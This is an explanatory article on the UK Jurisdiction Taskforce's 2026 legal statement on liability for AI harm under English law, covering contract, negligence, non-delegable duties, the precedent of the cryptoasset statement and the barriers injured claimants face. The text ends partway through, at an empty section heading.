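# The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harm under English law

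## What the taskforce published and the law it applies

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on who is liable when artificial intelligence (AI) causes unintended harm. The taskforce concluded that the existing private law of England and Wales, mainly contract and negligence, can deal with such harm without a special regime for AI.

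*Liability for AI Harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement, the taskforce's term for its best answer to an important question of English law. It is not law, so judges don't have to follow it, though they have cited earlier statements. The final text is 130 pages long, and the account of it below relies on summaries that law firms, barristers' chambers and the legal press published afterwards.

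### Who wrote it

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is part of LawtechUK, a programme for growing the British legal-technology industry. The Ministry of Justice funds the programme through a grant, and CodeBase and Legal Geek run it. On its website, the taskforce describes itself as an "industry-led initiative" to promote English law and the UK's jurisdictions for technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is the judge at the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Two more senior judges, Lord Justice Snowden and Sir Antony Zacaroli, sit with him, alongside barristers, a member of the Law Commission (the public body that reviews the law and recommends reforms) and people from the City of London Corporation, the law firm Linklaters and the software company DocuSign. The Financial Conduct Authority has an observer on the taskforce. Because the taskforce's job is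 to promote English law, it would presumably rather find that law fit for purpose, and its confidence deserves to be read with that in mind.

The most reliable founding date for the taskforce is 2018, which Vos (2025) gives in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*. He was its chair by 2019 at the latest. The taskforce's website, a report of the launch in the legal trade paper the Law Gazette, and a notice from the barristers' chambers 5RB, *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, all give 2020. That can't be right, because the Law Gazette was already reporting on the taskforce's first consultation in 2019, and Regulation Tomorrow's *UKJT consultation on issues underlying cryptoassets, DLT and smart contracts* (2019) dates that consultation to 9 May.

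In the same speech, Vos explained why the taskforce turned to AI after publishing three statements on digital assets, which covered cryptoassets and smart contracts (November 2019), digital securities (February 2023) and insolvency (April 2024). The European Union was working on a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss, and a project on AI liability had begun in the United States. People in Britain were also calling for new liabilities, and Vos thought the government should have a reliable account of the current law when considering those calls. Perhaps the strongest reason, in his view, was commercial, because developers and users of AI did not know when they might be liable. The EU has since dropped its directive (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

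Vos also promised that the work would monitor "whether or not statutory intervention or underpinning is required". By the launch, the drafters had a narrower aim. Matthew Lavy KC, the barrister who led them, told the audience, "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be." Such an opinion is hard to avoid entirely, because concluding that the law can cope without a special regime weakens the case for legislation.

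Lavy wrote the statement with five other barristers: Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also names eight experts they consulted: the professors Ryan Abbott, Sarah Green and Peter Wills, the barristers Lawrence Akka KC and David Quest KC, and Matt Frank, Michael Workman and Tom Whittaker, who heads advice on AI at the law firm Burges Salmon. Akka, Green and Quest are also members of the taskforce, so the consultation was only partly external.

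The taskforce set up a subcommittee on liability for AI harm in December 2024. It opened a consultation on a draft statement on 14 January 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, or on 15 January, according to Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce held an online event on 27 January and took written comments until 13 February. It asked whether it had picked the right areas of uncertainty and whether its definition of AI was a good one, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. It published the final statement on the evening of 7 July at an event at the Law Society.

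### What it covers

The taskforce considered only non-deliberate harm, meaning harm caused by people who did not set out to cause any. This excludes the liability of a fraudster who clones a voice with AI, although the taskforce did consider whether the company that built the tool might have to compensate the victim. The statement covers private law, under which one person or company claims against another, but not criminal penalties or regulators' fines. It is also limited to England and Wales, as Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own law.

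Within those limits, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement covers negligence, vicarious liability (liability for a wrong that someone else committed, typically an employee), professional liability, product liability and the law on false statements, which includes defamation. It excludes the economic torts (wrongs such as persuading someone to break a contract), competition claims, intellectual property, data protection, the formation of contracts by AI, and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. It therefore doesn't address many of the AI disputes that newspaper readers will have heard of, such as a novelist's complaint that her books were used to train a model, or a family's loss of benefits because of an algorithm's error.

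The exclusion of public authorities can't be complete, though, because one of the taskforce's examples is an NHS trust, a public body, that uses a faulty diagnostic tool on a patient. Presumably the taskforce meant to exclude claims peculiar to public bodies, such as a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision, and to cover the ordinary duties that a public hospital shares with a private one.

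### What counts as AI

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer reported that in the January draft, "autonomous" meant able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The taskforce kept the short definition after the consultation. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the final text, lists three difficulties that come with autonomy: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning between them is opaque, and the user has only limited control over the output.

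A lender's program that simply refuses anyone who earns less than £20,000 is not AI in the taskforce's sense, even if it saves a lot of work, because it has none of the three marks. It refuses an applicant on £19,000 every time, any clerk can read the rule and explain the refusal, and the lender can change the result by changing the figure. A chatbot has all three marks. Two people who type in the same question may get different answers. The model produces each answer using billions of numerical settings that it acquired in training, and no engineer can read those settings the way a clerk can read the lender's rule. A user can ask for a careful answer but can't ensure that it is true.

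Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended the January event, makes the same distinction but explains it by calling AI systems "non-deterministic". That isn't quite the test. A tool that marks tumours on scans, one of the taskforce's main examples, may well return the same result for the same scan every time. But nobody wrote down the rule it uses to find a tumour, and nobody can say beforehand what it will mark on a new scan. 5RB describes the subject too narrowly, as *generative* AI, the kind that produces text or pictures. The drafters also had robots and self-driving vehicles in mind.

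Some programs will be borderline, for instance a rule-based system so large that its behaviour surprises its own makers. Whether such a program counts as AI makes little legal difference, because the taskforce's definition only marks out the subject of its statement. Somebody who suffers loss because of the program would bring the same claim, under the same contract and negligence law, either way. The definition would matter more in an Act of Parliament that put special duties on AI companies, because it would decide who had those duties.

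### Who stands between the model and the person harmed

Several businesses are usually involved in an AI system before it harms anyone. The taskforce took its list of them from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. One of the statement's examples, a radiologist who reviews medical scans with the help of AI, can easily be extended to include every business on the list.

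| Participant | In the radiology example |
| --- | --- |
| Data provider | An archive that supplies scans and doctors' notes for training |
| Foundation model developer | A company that trains a general-purpose model able to handle images and text |
| Application developer | A firm that builds a scan-reading product on top of that model |
| Hosting supplier | The cloud company whose computers run the product |
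| User | The hospital that buys the product and the radiologist who works with it |
| Affected third party | The patient |

"User" here covers businesses as well as individuals, according to Robolawyer, whose author asked about the word at the January event. A business, professional or public body that uses an AI system is also called a deployer. That term is clearer, because the patient at the end of the chain may never use the system themselves. One company can have several roles in the chain. OpenAI and Google, for example, develop foundation models and also run chatbots built on them.

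No participant in the AI supply chain can see all of it, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. The model developer may not know that a hospital is relying on its model, and the hospital can do little to check what went into the model's training. This matters greatly in negligence, because much of that law depends on what a person could have foreseen.

### Contract, negligence and strict liability

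The law is easier to learn from an example without AI. Suppose the owner of a delivery van takes it to a garage for new brakes, and the mechanic leaves a bolt loose. Two days later the brakes fail and the van hits a cyclist.

Judges developed the law on what a careless garage owes to a cyclist case by case, rather than through an Act of Parliament. Law made this way is called common law. Under the rule of precedent, a court must follow the earlier decisions of the courts above it. The cyclist doesn't need an earlier case about the same bolt or make of van. His lawyer will cite older decisions about careless repairs, and the judge will treat the new facts as alike or explain why they differ. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects courts to handle AI in the same way, extending existing decisions by analogy a step at a time.

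The van's owner can sue the garage if it breaks any promise in their contract. If the contract doesn't mention quality, the law will generally add a term that the garage must use reasonable care and skill. If the garage also guaranteed in writing that the brakes would last a year, and they don't, it has broken the contract however careful the mechanic was. Similarly, the taskforce said in January that a developer that warrants a certain level of accuracy is in breach if its AI system falls short, even if nobody was careless. A contract can also limit liability, but the law restricts this. For example, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

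The cyclist has no contract with the garage, so its terms don't bind him. He has to rely on tort, the law on wrongs for which people are liable without having agreed to anything. The taskforce divides the subject the same way, into responsibilities that people take on voluntarily and liability that the law imposes. It expects contract to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain, and in January it thought that commercial cases needing a negligence analysis might be rare. That is plausible for companies that trade with each other, but contract offers little to the person in the last row of the table, who often has no contract with anyone.

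Negligence is the tort that matters most here, and the cyclist must establish four things.

1. The garage owed him a duty of care, meaning that the law required it to take care for people in his position. For someone who repairs brakes and the people who share the road with them, that is uncontroversial. In a new kind of case it may be the main battle.
2. The garage breached the duty by falling below the standard of care. The yardstick is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and for a professional it is what a reasonable body of that profession would have done. A competent mechanic tightens the bolt.
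3. The breach caused the loss. The usual method is the but-for test, under which the cyclist has to show that he would not have been hit but for the loose bolt. If the driver had fallen asleep and never touched the pedal, the van would have hit him anyway, and the claim against the garage fails.
4. The loss was sufficiently foreseeable. A collision is exactly what one would expect from bad brakes.

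The cyclist has to prove his case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. He can't sue the van, and nobody can sue an AI system, because neither is a legal person. The taskforce therefore started from the position that every claim about AI has to be brought against a human being or an organisation.

All this depends on fault. If the mechanic had done his work properly, but the bolt had left the factory with a hidden flaw despite all reasonable care by its maker, nobody would have been negligent and the cyclist would generally bear the loss himself. The main exception is strict liability under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA), which makes the maker of a defective product liable for death, personal injury or damage to private property without proof of carelessness. The cyclist could therefore claim against the maker of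 the bolt. The taskforce thinks this exception is narrow for AI, covering a robot or a self-driving vehicle but probably not software on its own. The Law Commission has said it will review that point.

The kind of loss also matters. The cyclist's broken leg is physical harm, and he can claim the wages he loses while it mends because they follow from the injury. If the police close the road after the accident and a bakery on it loses a day's trade, the bakery's loss is purely economic, because it has suffered no injury or property damage. In negligence it will normally recover nothing, however foreseeable the loss was, unless it had a special relationship with the garage in which the garage had assumed responsibility towards it. For example, if a man thinking of buying the van had asked the garage for a free report on its condition, and the garage had given one knowing that he would rely on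 it, he could probably claim for the money he lost on a bad van.

Much of the harm AI causes in business will be financial loss, like the bakery's, rather than physical injury, like the cyclist's. The draft gave the example of a system that wrongly predicts a commodity's price, leading a company to make a losing trade. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system underestimates Christmas demand for its best-selling product. The retailer presumably has a contract with the supplier of the forecasting application and can sue under it, subject to any limits it accepted. It may well have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. To succeed against that developer in negligence, it would have to show that the developer had assumed responsibility to it, which is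 much harder than showing that the forecast was bad.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The taskforce's conclusions barely changed after the consultation, but the statement grew from a draft that Robolawyer put at 90 pages. Mishcon de Reya identifies four additions. The first concerns non-delegable duties, where the holder of a duty stays liable even after giving the task to someone else. For example, a garage owes its mechanics a safe system of work and is liable even if an outside consultant designed the system badly. The second is material contribution, a rule that can relax the but-for test where several parties' breaches have each added to a single harm. The third is contributory negligence, under which a court reduces the damages of a person who was partly to blame, such as a cyclist riding at night without lights. The fourth is a rewritten passage on defamation,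 which now makes liability for publishing a false statement by AI depend on whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication.

Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds that the final text puts more weight on professionals' duties to investigate an AI system before using it and to check its output afterwards. This looks like a change of emphasis, since HSF Kramer had found both duties in the draft.

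## The case that existing English law is enough

The taskforce's argument starts from the rule that an AI system can't be liable for anything. Unlike a company, an AI system isn't a person under English law, so it can't own property, sign contracts or be sued. When one causes harm, responsibility has to fall on somebody who developed, deployed or used it, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

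Under this rule, a company can't tell a court that its software made the decision alone and should take the blame. Only a person or an organisation can be made to pay, but the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will be. The taskforce accepts that where nobody was at fault or gave a contractual warranty, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which generally means that the victim bears it. The rest of its argument therefore has to show that someone will be liable in contract or tort often enough.

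### Contract and the retailer's bad Christmas

The taskforce sees "no special difficulty" in a contract whose subject is AI. A good test of this is Clyde & Co's example of a retailer whose AI system underestimated Christmas demand for its best-selling product. Suppose the product is a toy that earns the retailer £20 profit per sale. The retailer ordered 50,000 based on the system's forecast but could have sold 200,000, so it lost £3 million in profit.

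If the supplier warranted, for instance, that the system's December forecasts would come within 15% of actual demand, the retailer only has to compare the forecast with actual sales demand. It doesn't matter why the model got the toy wrong, or whether anyone could find out. A warranty lets the parties decide in advance who pays for a bad result, and this is probably the strongest part of the taskforce's case.

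If the supplier promised nothing about accuracy, the retailer has a weaker case. It can still rely on the implied promise of reasonable care and skill, but the supplier can answer that it built and tested the system competently and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. The retailer then has to show what a competent supplier would have done differently, which is again difficult because the model is opaque.

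An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, often a claim by someone outside the contract. In Clyde & Co's example, shareholders also allege that the retailer made inaccurate disclosures to the market. A wide enough indemnity could let the retailer pass the cost of that claim to the supplier, although presumably few suppliers would agree to one.

The supplier's terms, however, will usually limit what the retailer can recover. Suppose they exclude liability for lost profit and cap all other liability at a year's fees, £200,000. If both clauses are enforceable, the retailer recovers nothing, because its only loss is lost profit.

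Clauses that exclude or cap liability are subject to what the taskforce, in Enyo Law's account, calls the "normal rules limiting freedom of contract". Between businesses, the main rules are in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The Act bans a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other loss caused by its negligence only if the clause is reasonable. The same test applies to most exclusions for breach of contract when the customer deals on the supplier's written standard terms. The supplier has to prove that the clause was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Judges consider who had the stronger bargaining position and whether the customer could have got better terms elsewhere. For a cap, they also consider what the supplier could afford and insure against.

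In two older software cases, the courts reached opposite results on whether a supplier could rely on a cap on its liability. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), the supplier's program overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, but it was insured for £50 million, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a company that sold computer products claimed about £5.5 million over a failed sales system. The Court of Appeal upheld terms that excluded indirect losses and capped the rest at roughly the £100,000 the company had paid, largely because two experienced businesses with similar bargaining power had negotiated them.

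A judge could decide the retailer's case without inventing any law, as the taskforce argues, but the retailer's lawyers would struggle to predict whether it would get £3 million or nothing.

The 1977 Act's main controls also don't apply where English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, a gap that matters for a group trying to attract foreign business. If a Californian developer and a German retailer with no other link to Britain pick English law, the developer can exclude far more liability than it could against a retailer in Leeds. Consumers get stronger protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. For example, a trader who sells an app to a consumer can't exclude the requirement that it be of satisfactory quality, and the trader's other terms generally have to be fair.

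A supplier that loses to the retailer will want to recover the money from the developer of the underlying model, but the developer's terms may prevent that. Clyde & Co expects developers to exclude liability for a customer's particular use of the model and to make the customer responsible for testing and oversight. A&O Shearman calls suppliers in this position the "squeezed middle". A small firm may not have much room to negotiate these terms with a large developer.

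### Negligence and the habit of analogy

For people without a contract, the taskforce relies mainly on negligence. It sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence can't apply to failures of AI and, in many cases, no practical difficulty either, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*. In the taskforce's example, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan with AI or with the naked eye. If she uses the tool carelessly and misses a tumour, a court can ask, as usual, what a competent radiologist would have done.

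History supports the claim that courts can extend old decisions to new facts. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her bottle of ginger beer. Her friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could still owe a duty to the person who consumed its product. Within ten years, and without new legislation, courts had applied the principle to woollen underpants that gave their wearer dermatitis and to a lift that a contractor had repaired badly.

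Courts have also begun to deal with software that acts without a human watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued, among other things, that they rested on a mistake. Programs can't be mistaken in the legal sense, so the majority asked what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote the relevant program. This adapted an old rule sensibly, but the case was easier than many AI cases will be because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce cites the case when it discusses machine learning, where it expects courts to focus on the data developers fed into a system and how they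 tested its output.

In the January draft, the taskforce went further and said that areas of "true novelty" were rare. It considered that many potential AI harms involve unfamiliar facts but fairly straightforward law, according to the technology-law society SCL in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). That seems right for the radiologist, but less obviously right for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input, or for groups of agents that affect each other's behaviour. In the final text, according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops. This concession is larger than it may look, because such systems are no longer unusual.

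Some academics, including the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2025), object to treating AI as an exception in tort law. People and animals can also be unpredictable and opaque. A farmer can't know why a bull charges, and a teacher can't foresee everything a six-year-old will do, yet courts have long asked whether the farmer and the teacher took reasonable care. Mandagere reports that the taskforce itself compares autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't relieve a careless adult of liability.

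The comparison with a bull supports the taskforce less well. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable without being careless, because Parliament decided that negligence wasn't enough. Parliament has also legislated for machines. Judges adapted negligence to the motor car, but in 1930 Parliament made drivers insure against injuring other people, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes an insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. So history supports the claim that common law can adapt to a new technology, but gives much less support to the claim that it can do so without Parliament's help.

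### Employers and their machines

AI's lack of legal personality changes the result most clearly in vicarious liability. An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong itself, but only if its employee has. An AI system can't owe anyone a duty, so it can't commit a legal wrong, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it.

An employer can still be liable for what its staff do with AI. Suppose a hospital tells its radiologists to look at every scan, including those its AI tool marks as clear. One of them approves forty clear results without opening the images, one of which shows an obvious tumour. She is negligent, and the hospital is liable, just as it would be if she had skipped the scans to go home early.

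Now suppose she did look carefully, but the tumour was so faint that any competent colleague would have missed it and accepted the tool's answer. She has committed no wrong, so the hospital cannot be vicariously liable. Clyde & Co's article on clinical claims, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), predicts that defendants will make this argument when a clinician reasonably relied on an output that turned out to be wrong.

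Oddly, this means that people injured by a business can lose one route to compensation when it replaces a worker with AI. If a forklift driver carelessly runs into a visitor to a warehouse, his employer pays, however well it chose and trained him. If an autonomous forklift makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee, so the visitor has to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps in how it tested or supervised the machine, or bring a claim against the manufacturer for a defective product.

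### The hospital that did nothing wrong

The taskforce closed part of this gap in the final text by adding non-delegable duties. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech old law part 2*, the leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a duty it couldn't hand over, so it would be liable for any negligence by the people running the lesson.

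The court gave five features of such cases. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant. An existing relationship between them places her in the defendant's care, and the court can infer from it a duty to protect her. She has no control over how the defendant carries out its duties. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function integral to what it took on. The third party has been negligent in performing that function.

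The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it in patient care. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust took responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman reports that the trust is liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe.

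This is probably narrower than strict liability for AI. The trust may be blameless, but the fifth feature in *Woodland* is that the third party was negligent. In the taskforce's example, the defect was the developer's fault. If the developer had done everything a competent developer would do and the tool still missed the tumour, the patient would struggle to bring her case within *Woodland*.

A second difficulty comes from the difference between giving someone a task and buying a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal flew off a hand tool and into a worker's eye. The manufacturer had made the tool negligently, but the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier and had no way of finding the flaw. The House of Lords held that the employer wasn't liable, even though an employer can't delegate its duty to provide safe equipment. Parliament reversed the result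 for employees, but not for patients, in the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969.

A trust's lawyers could argue that a scan-reading product is a piece of equipment, like the tool in *Davie*. The patient's lawyers would say that it does a radiologist's work, and that a hospital which sends its scans to an outside radiologist would be liable for that radiologist's negligence. The taskforce's position fits the patient's argument, which looks stronger when the system does more of the diagnosis by itself. The argument is harder to apply to a program that only sharpens the image for a human reader. The NHS example is a good prediction, but the law will not be settled until a court decides the point.

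If the trust does have to pay, it can try to recover the money. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court can order another party that is liable for the same damage to pay whatever share is just and equitable, up to the whole amount. Suppose the patient wins £2 million and the judge thinks the developer was 80% responsible. The trust pays the patient in full and then claims £1.6 million from the developer. It must show that the developer would have been liable to the patient, and it generally has two years to bring the claim. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that the contract between the trust and the developer may prevent or limit such a claim. Clyde & Co therefore advises healthcare providers to get robust indemnities when they buy these tools.

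This arrangement is good for the patient because she sues one familiar defendant that has the money to pay, and the trust bears the risk that the developer has gone out of business. But non-delegable duties are rare. Hospitals, schools, prisons, care homes and employers can owe them, but a bank or an online shop will not normally owe one to its customers.

### What the statement is worth in court

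A judge is free to disagree with all of this. Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce warns readers that the statement is not legal advice and that they shouldn't rely on it in any particular circumstances. Whittaker adds that it doesn't propose reforms. According to *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Morgan, 2026), the taskforce also accepts that a comprehensive analysis of so broad a subject is impossible. Lawyers will take the statement seriously because senior judges were involved, but those judges were not deciding a case and had no opposing parties to test the reasoning.

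The taskforce aims to promote English law, which also affects the weight of its statement. LawtechUK (2025) explains that a legal statement "seeks to demonstrate the ability of the common law" to respond to new technology. In March 2025, ten months before the draft appeared, Vos said he had long thought the sector "was in need of reassurance" about whether English law could provide redress for AI harm.

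Vos gave further reasons for the project in other speeches. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI Event*, in February 2025, he predicted that claims about AI, including claims that somebody should have used it but didn't, would become one of the biggest fields of legal work. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, a lecture in Sydney in August 2026, he said it was surprising that lawyers had thought so little about liability since the launch of ChatGPT. He accepted that common lawyers might find it obvious that negligence applied to AI, but said many other people were unsure how it would apply.

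His main argument in Sydney was about competition between legal systems. He thought the European Union's new product liability rules would cause difficulty and even confusion, and he noted that American courts disagree about whether the constitutional protection of free speech shields AI companies from claims. He said businesses would choose the systems that offered clarity. That is a good argument for explaining English contract law to businesses, but it is less relevant to a patient or a pedestrian, who doesn't choose which country's law applies when a machine injures her.

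It is also hard to reconcile with the taskforce's main argument, which depends on the common law being flexible. Morgan, a partner at HSF Kramer, says, "Adaptability is not the same as legal certainty." A judge may or may not extend an old case to new facts, and nobody knows who will pay until the judge decides.

### Whether the cryptoasset record carries over

The best evidence that a legal statement can influence judges is the reception of the taskforce's first one, which concluded in November 2019 that cryptoassets could be property. The question was awkward because a bitcoin fits neither of the two kinds of personal property that English law traditionally recognised: things a person can physically possess, such as a watch, and rights a person can enforce by legal action, such as a debt.

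The High Court dealt with this within weeks, in *AA v Persons Unknown*. Hackers had locked a company's computers, and its insurer, which had paid a ransom in bitcoin, wanted an order to preserve the coins it had traced. Mr Justice Bryan held that bitcoin was property. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown summary case note* (2020) reports that he drew on the taskforce's reasoning and agreed that bitcoin met the established test of being definable, identifiable by others, capable of passing to them and reasonably permanent. He said the statement didn't bind him but called its analysis "compelling", according to Simmons & Simmons's *Cryptoassets are property*.

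This was a quick success, but CMS warns against reading too much into it in *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property*, because the insurer was asking for a temporary order and the judge heard no argument from the other side. In April 2020 the High Court of New Zealand also treated cryptoassets as property in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia*, which Outer Temple Chambers discusses in *Cryptoassets The Person in Property* (2020).

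In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), an English court considered after a full trial whether cryptocurrency is property. The claimant was trying to recover stolen cryptocurrency from an exchange called Bitkub. By then the court had many more sources to consider, and SCL's *High Court considers cryptocurrency status in English law* describes how the judge looked at *AA* and other temporary rulings, academic writing and a long Law Commission report. Parliament then passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirms that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. The Act was very short and confirmed the taskforce's view. But because legislation followed even the taskforce's most successful statement, on the same point, the cryptoasset story is slightly weaker as proof that the common law can manage alone.

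The taskforce's answers on negligence also depend heavily on the facts, whereas the central question in 2019 had a yes-or-no answer that a judge could adopt if she found the taskforce's reasons persuasive. A judge who agrees with everything the new statement says about what a reasonable developer should do must still decide whether the developer in her case did it, and both sides will need expensive lawyers to argue the point. The statement may well give her the right list of questions, but it can't help an injured patient as much as the 2019 statement helped the insurer in *AA*.

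This problem has already arisen with cryptocurrency. A company called Tulip Trading said that hackers had cut it off from its bitcoin, and it claimed $4.5 billion from sixteen software developers, arguing that they had a duty to help it. In 2022 the High Court held that they owed no such duty, either as fiduciaries (people who must put another's interests first) or in negligence, as reported in Mondaq's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV & others* (2022). In February 2023 the Court of Appeal held that a fiduciary duty was at least arguable, so the claim could go to trial. The courts disagreed about the developers' duties to bitcoin owners even though they agreed that bitcoin was property.

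Lord Justice Birss wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment. He later became the judiciary's lead judge for AI, and the King has since appointed him to succeed Vos, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*. The new head of civil justice has therefore already been willing to let an untested claim against software developers go to trial.

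## The case that injured people will still go without redress

Many of the taskforce's critics accept that someone injured by an AI system can have a good claim in English law, but they doubt that she will get any money.

### Finding a lawyer

In February 2026 the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured claimants, responded to the consultation on the draft with a paper also called *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The association welcomed the project but thought the draft said too little about how a claimant would get her case to court. The draft suggested that courts might relax the rules on causation where evidence is hard to obtain, but said it "remains to be seen" whether they would do so for AI. The association replied that any firm taking on such a case would run a very large risk, so the claimant would struggle to find a lawyer.

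This follows from the way English injury claims are funded. Legal aid covers very few of them, so most claimants use a "no win, no fee" agreement, under which the law firm earns nothing if the case fails. If the case succeeds, the defendant pays most of the firm's costs, and the firm can also charge its client a success fee, which the law limits to 25% of the client's damages for pain and past losses.

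Suppose a woman's claim is worth £120,000, all of it for pain and past losses, so the success fee can't exceed £30,000. If a careless driver hurt her, taking the case to trial might cost her solicitors £30,000. They stand to gain £30,000 or lose £30,000, and the case is worth running if it is more likely than not to succeed. If an AI system hurt her, they may need a software expert and a long fight over the developer's records, and the cost might be £150,000. For the same possible gain they could now lose five times as much, so they need a better than five-in-six chance of winning. (This assumes that a winning firm gets all its costs back, which is generous.)

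An unsettled point of law can easily push a case below that line. If the solicitors see a 90% chance of winning on the facts and a 70% chance that the judge will relax the causation rule, their overall chance of winning is 63%. A sensible firm will turn the claim down even though it would probably succeed.

The association's members earn their living from these claims, so they benefit from law that favours claimants. Firms also take on expensive and uncertain cases against hospitals every year, usually because the injuries are so serious that the damages run into millions. The funding problem is therefore likely to be worst for people with moderate injuries. It should ease as courts decide the first cases, although a developer that fears a bad precedent can settle the strong claims privately and leave the law uncertain.

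People who can't find a lawyer may ask a chatbot for help instead. The association says AI is already leading people to believe they have claims when they don't, and that some people without lawyers have filed documents full of invented case law. It worries that these people will have to pay the other side's costs. A losing claimant in an injury case is usually protected from those costs, but she can lose that protection if the judge throws the claim out because it had no reasonable basis, as a judge would with a claim that a chatbot made up.

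The association also asked for specially trained judges, and it objected to the draft's treatment of causation, defective products, driverless vehicles and radiologists.

### Defendants abroad

The draft gave the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The taskforce thought it made no difference whether the fault was in the fridge's AI system or in an ordinary electrical part. The association expects the manufacturer to spend heavily on showing that the AI chip was to blame, leaving the householder to pursue a chip maker that is probably outside the UK.

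That is too pessimistic about the law, because under the CPA the maker of a finished product is liable for a defective part inside it. But the fridge may also have come from abroad, in which case the householder can claim against the importer, if she can identify it. In the association's experience, importers sometimes lack the relevant insurance.

Software updates make this harder. The association asks whether the householder herself could be the importer if the fridge downloads a faulty update from a server in another country. She almost certainly could not, so there may be no importer. Under the CPA, an importer must bring in the product in the course of a business in order to supply it to someone else.

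To sue a foreign developer in negligence, a claimant generally needs the court's permission to serve the claim abroad. She has to show that there is a serious issue to try, that the case fits one of a list of grounds (for example, that she suffered damage in England) and that England is the proper place for the trial. Someone injured in England can often show all this, but the developer is entitled to dispute it, which adds legal costs before the court considers the accident itself. If she wins and the developer has no assets in Britain, she has to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Many large developers have British subsidiaries, but a subsidiary isn't liable for a model merely because its parent built it.

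The patient in the taskforce's NHS example avoids most of this, because she can sue the trust. The householder has no equivalent.

### Claims by a group

One faulty AI system can injure many people, and the association asked the taskforce whether their claims would fit the existing group litigation rules in Part 19 of the Civil Procedure Rules.

If a diagnostic tool missed tumours in 300 patients at forty hospitals, a court could make a group litigation order under Part 19 of the Civil Procedure Rules. One judge could then decide the issues the claims share, such as whether the developer tested the tool properly. Split equally, the £150,000 cost of proving that would be £500 per patient. Each patient would still have to pay for medical evidence showing what an earlier diagnosis would have changed for them.

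Each patient also has to join the group by bringing her own claim. Part 19 allows one person to sue on behalf of everyone with the same interest without asking them first, but the Supreme Court made it difficult to claim damages this way in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd sought compensation for about four million iPhone users, saying Google had secretly tracked their browsing. He failed, largely because the court would have had to look at what had happened to each user. The existing rules are therefore workable for 300 people with cancer but much less useful to a million people who have each lost £50 because of the same chatbot, since hardly any of them will bother to join.

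None of the four additions that Mishcon de Reya found in the final text deals with funding, foreign defendants or group claims.

### The Law Society and the Law Commission

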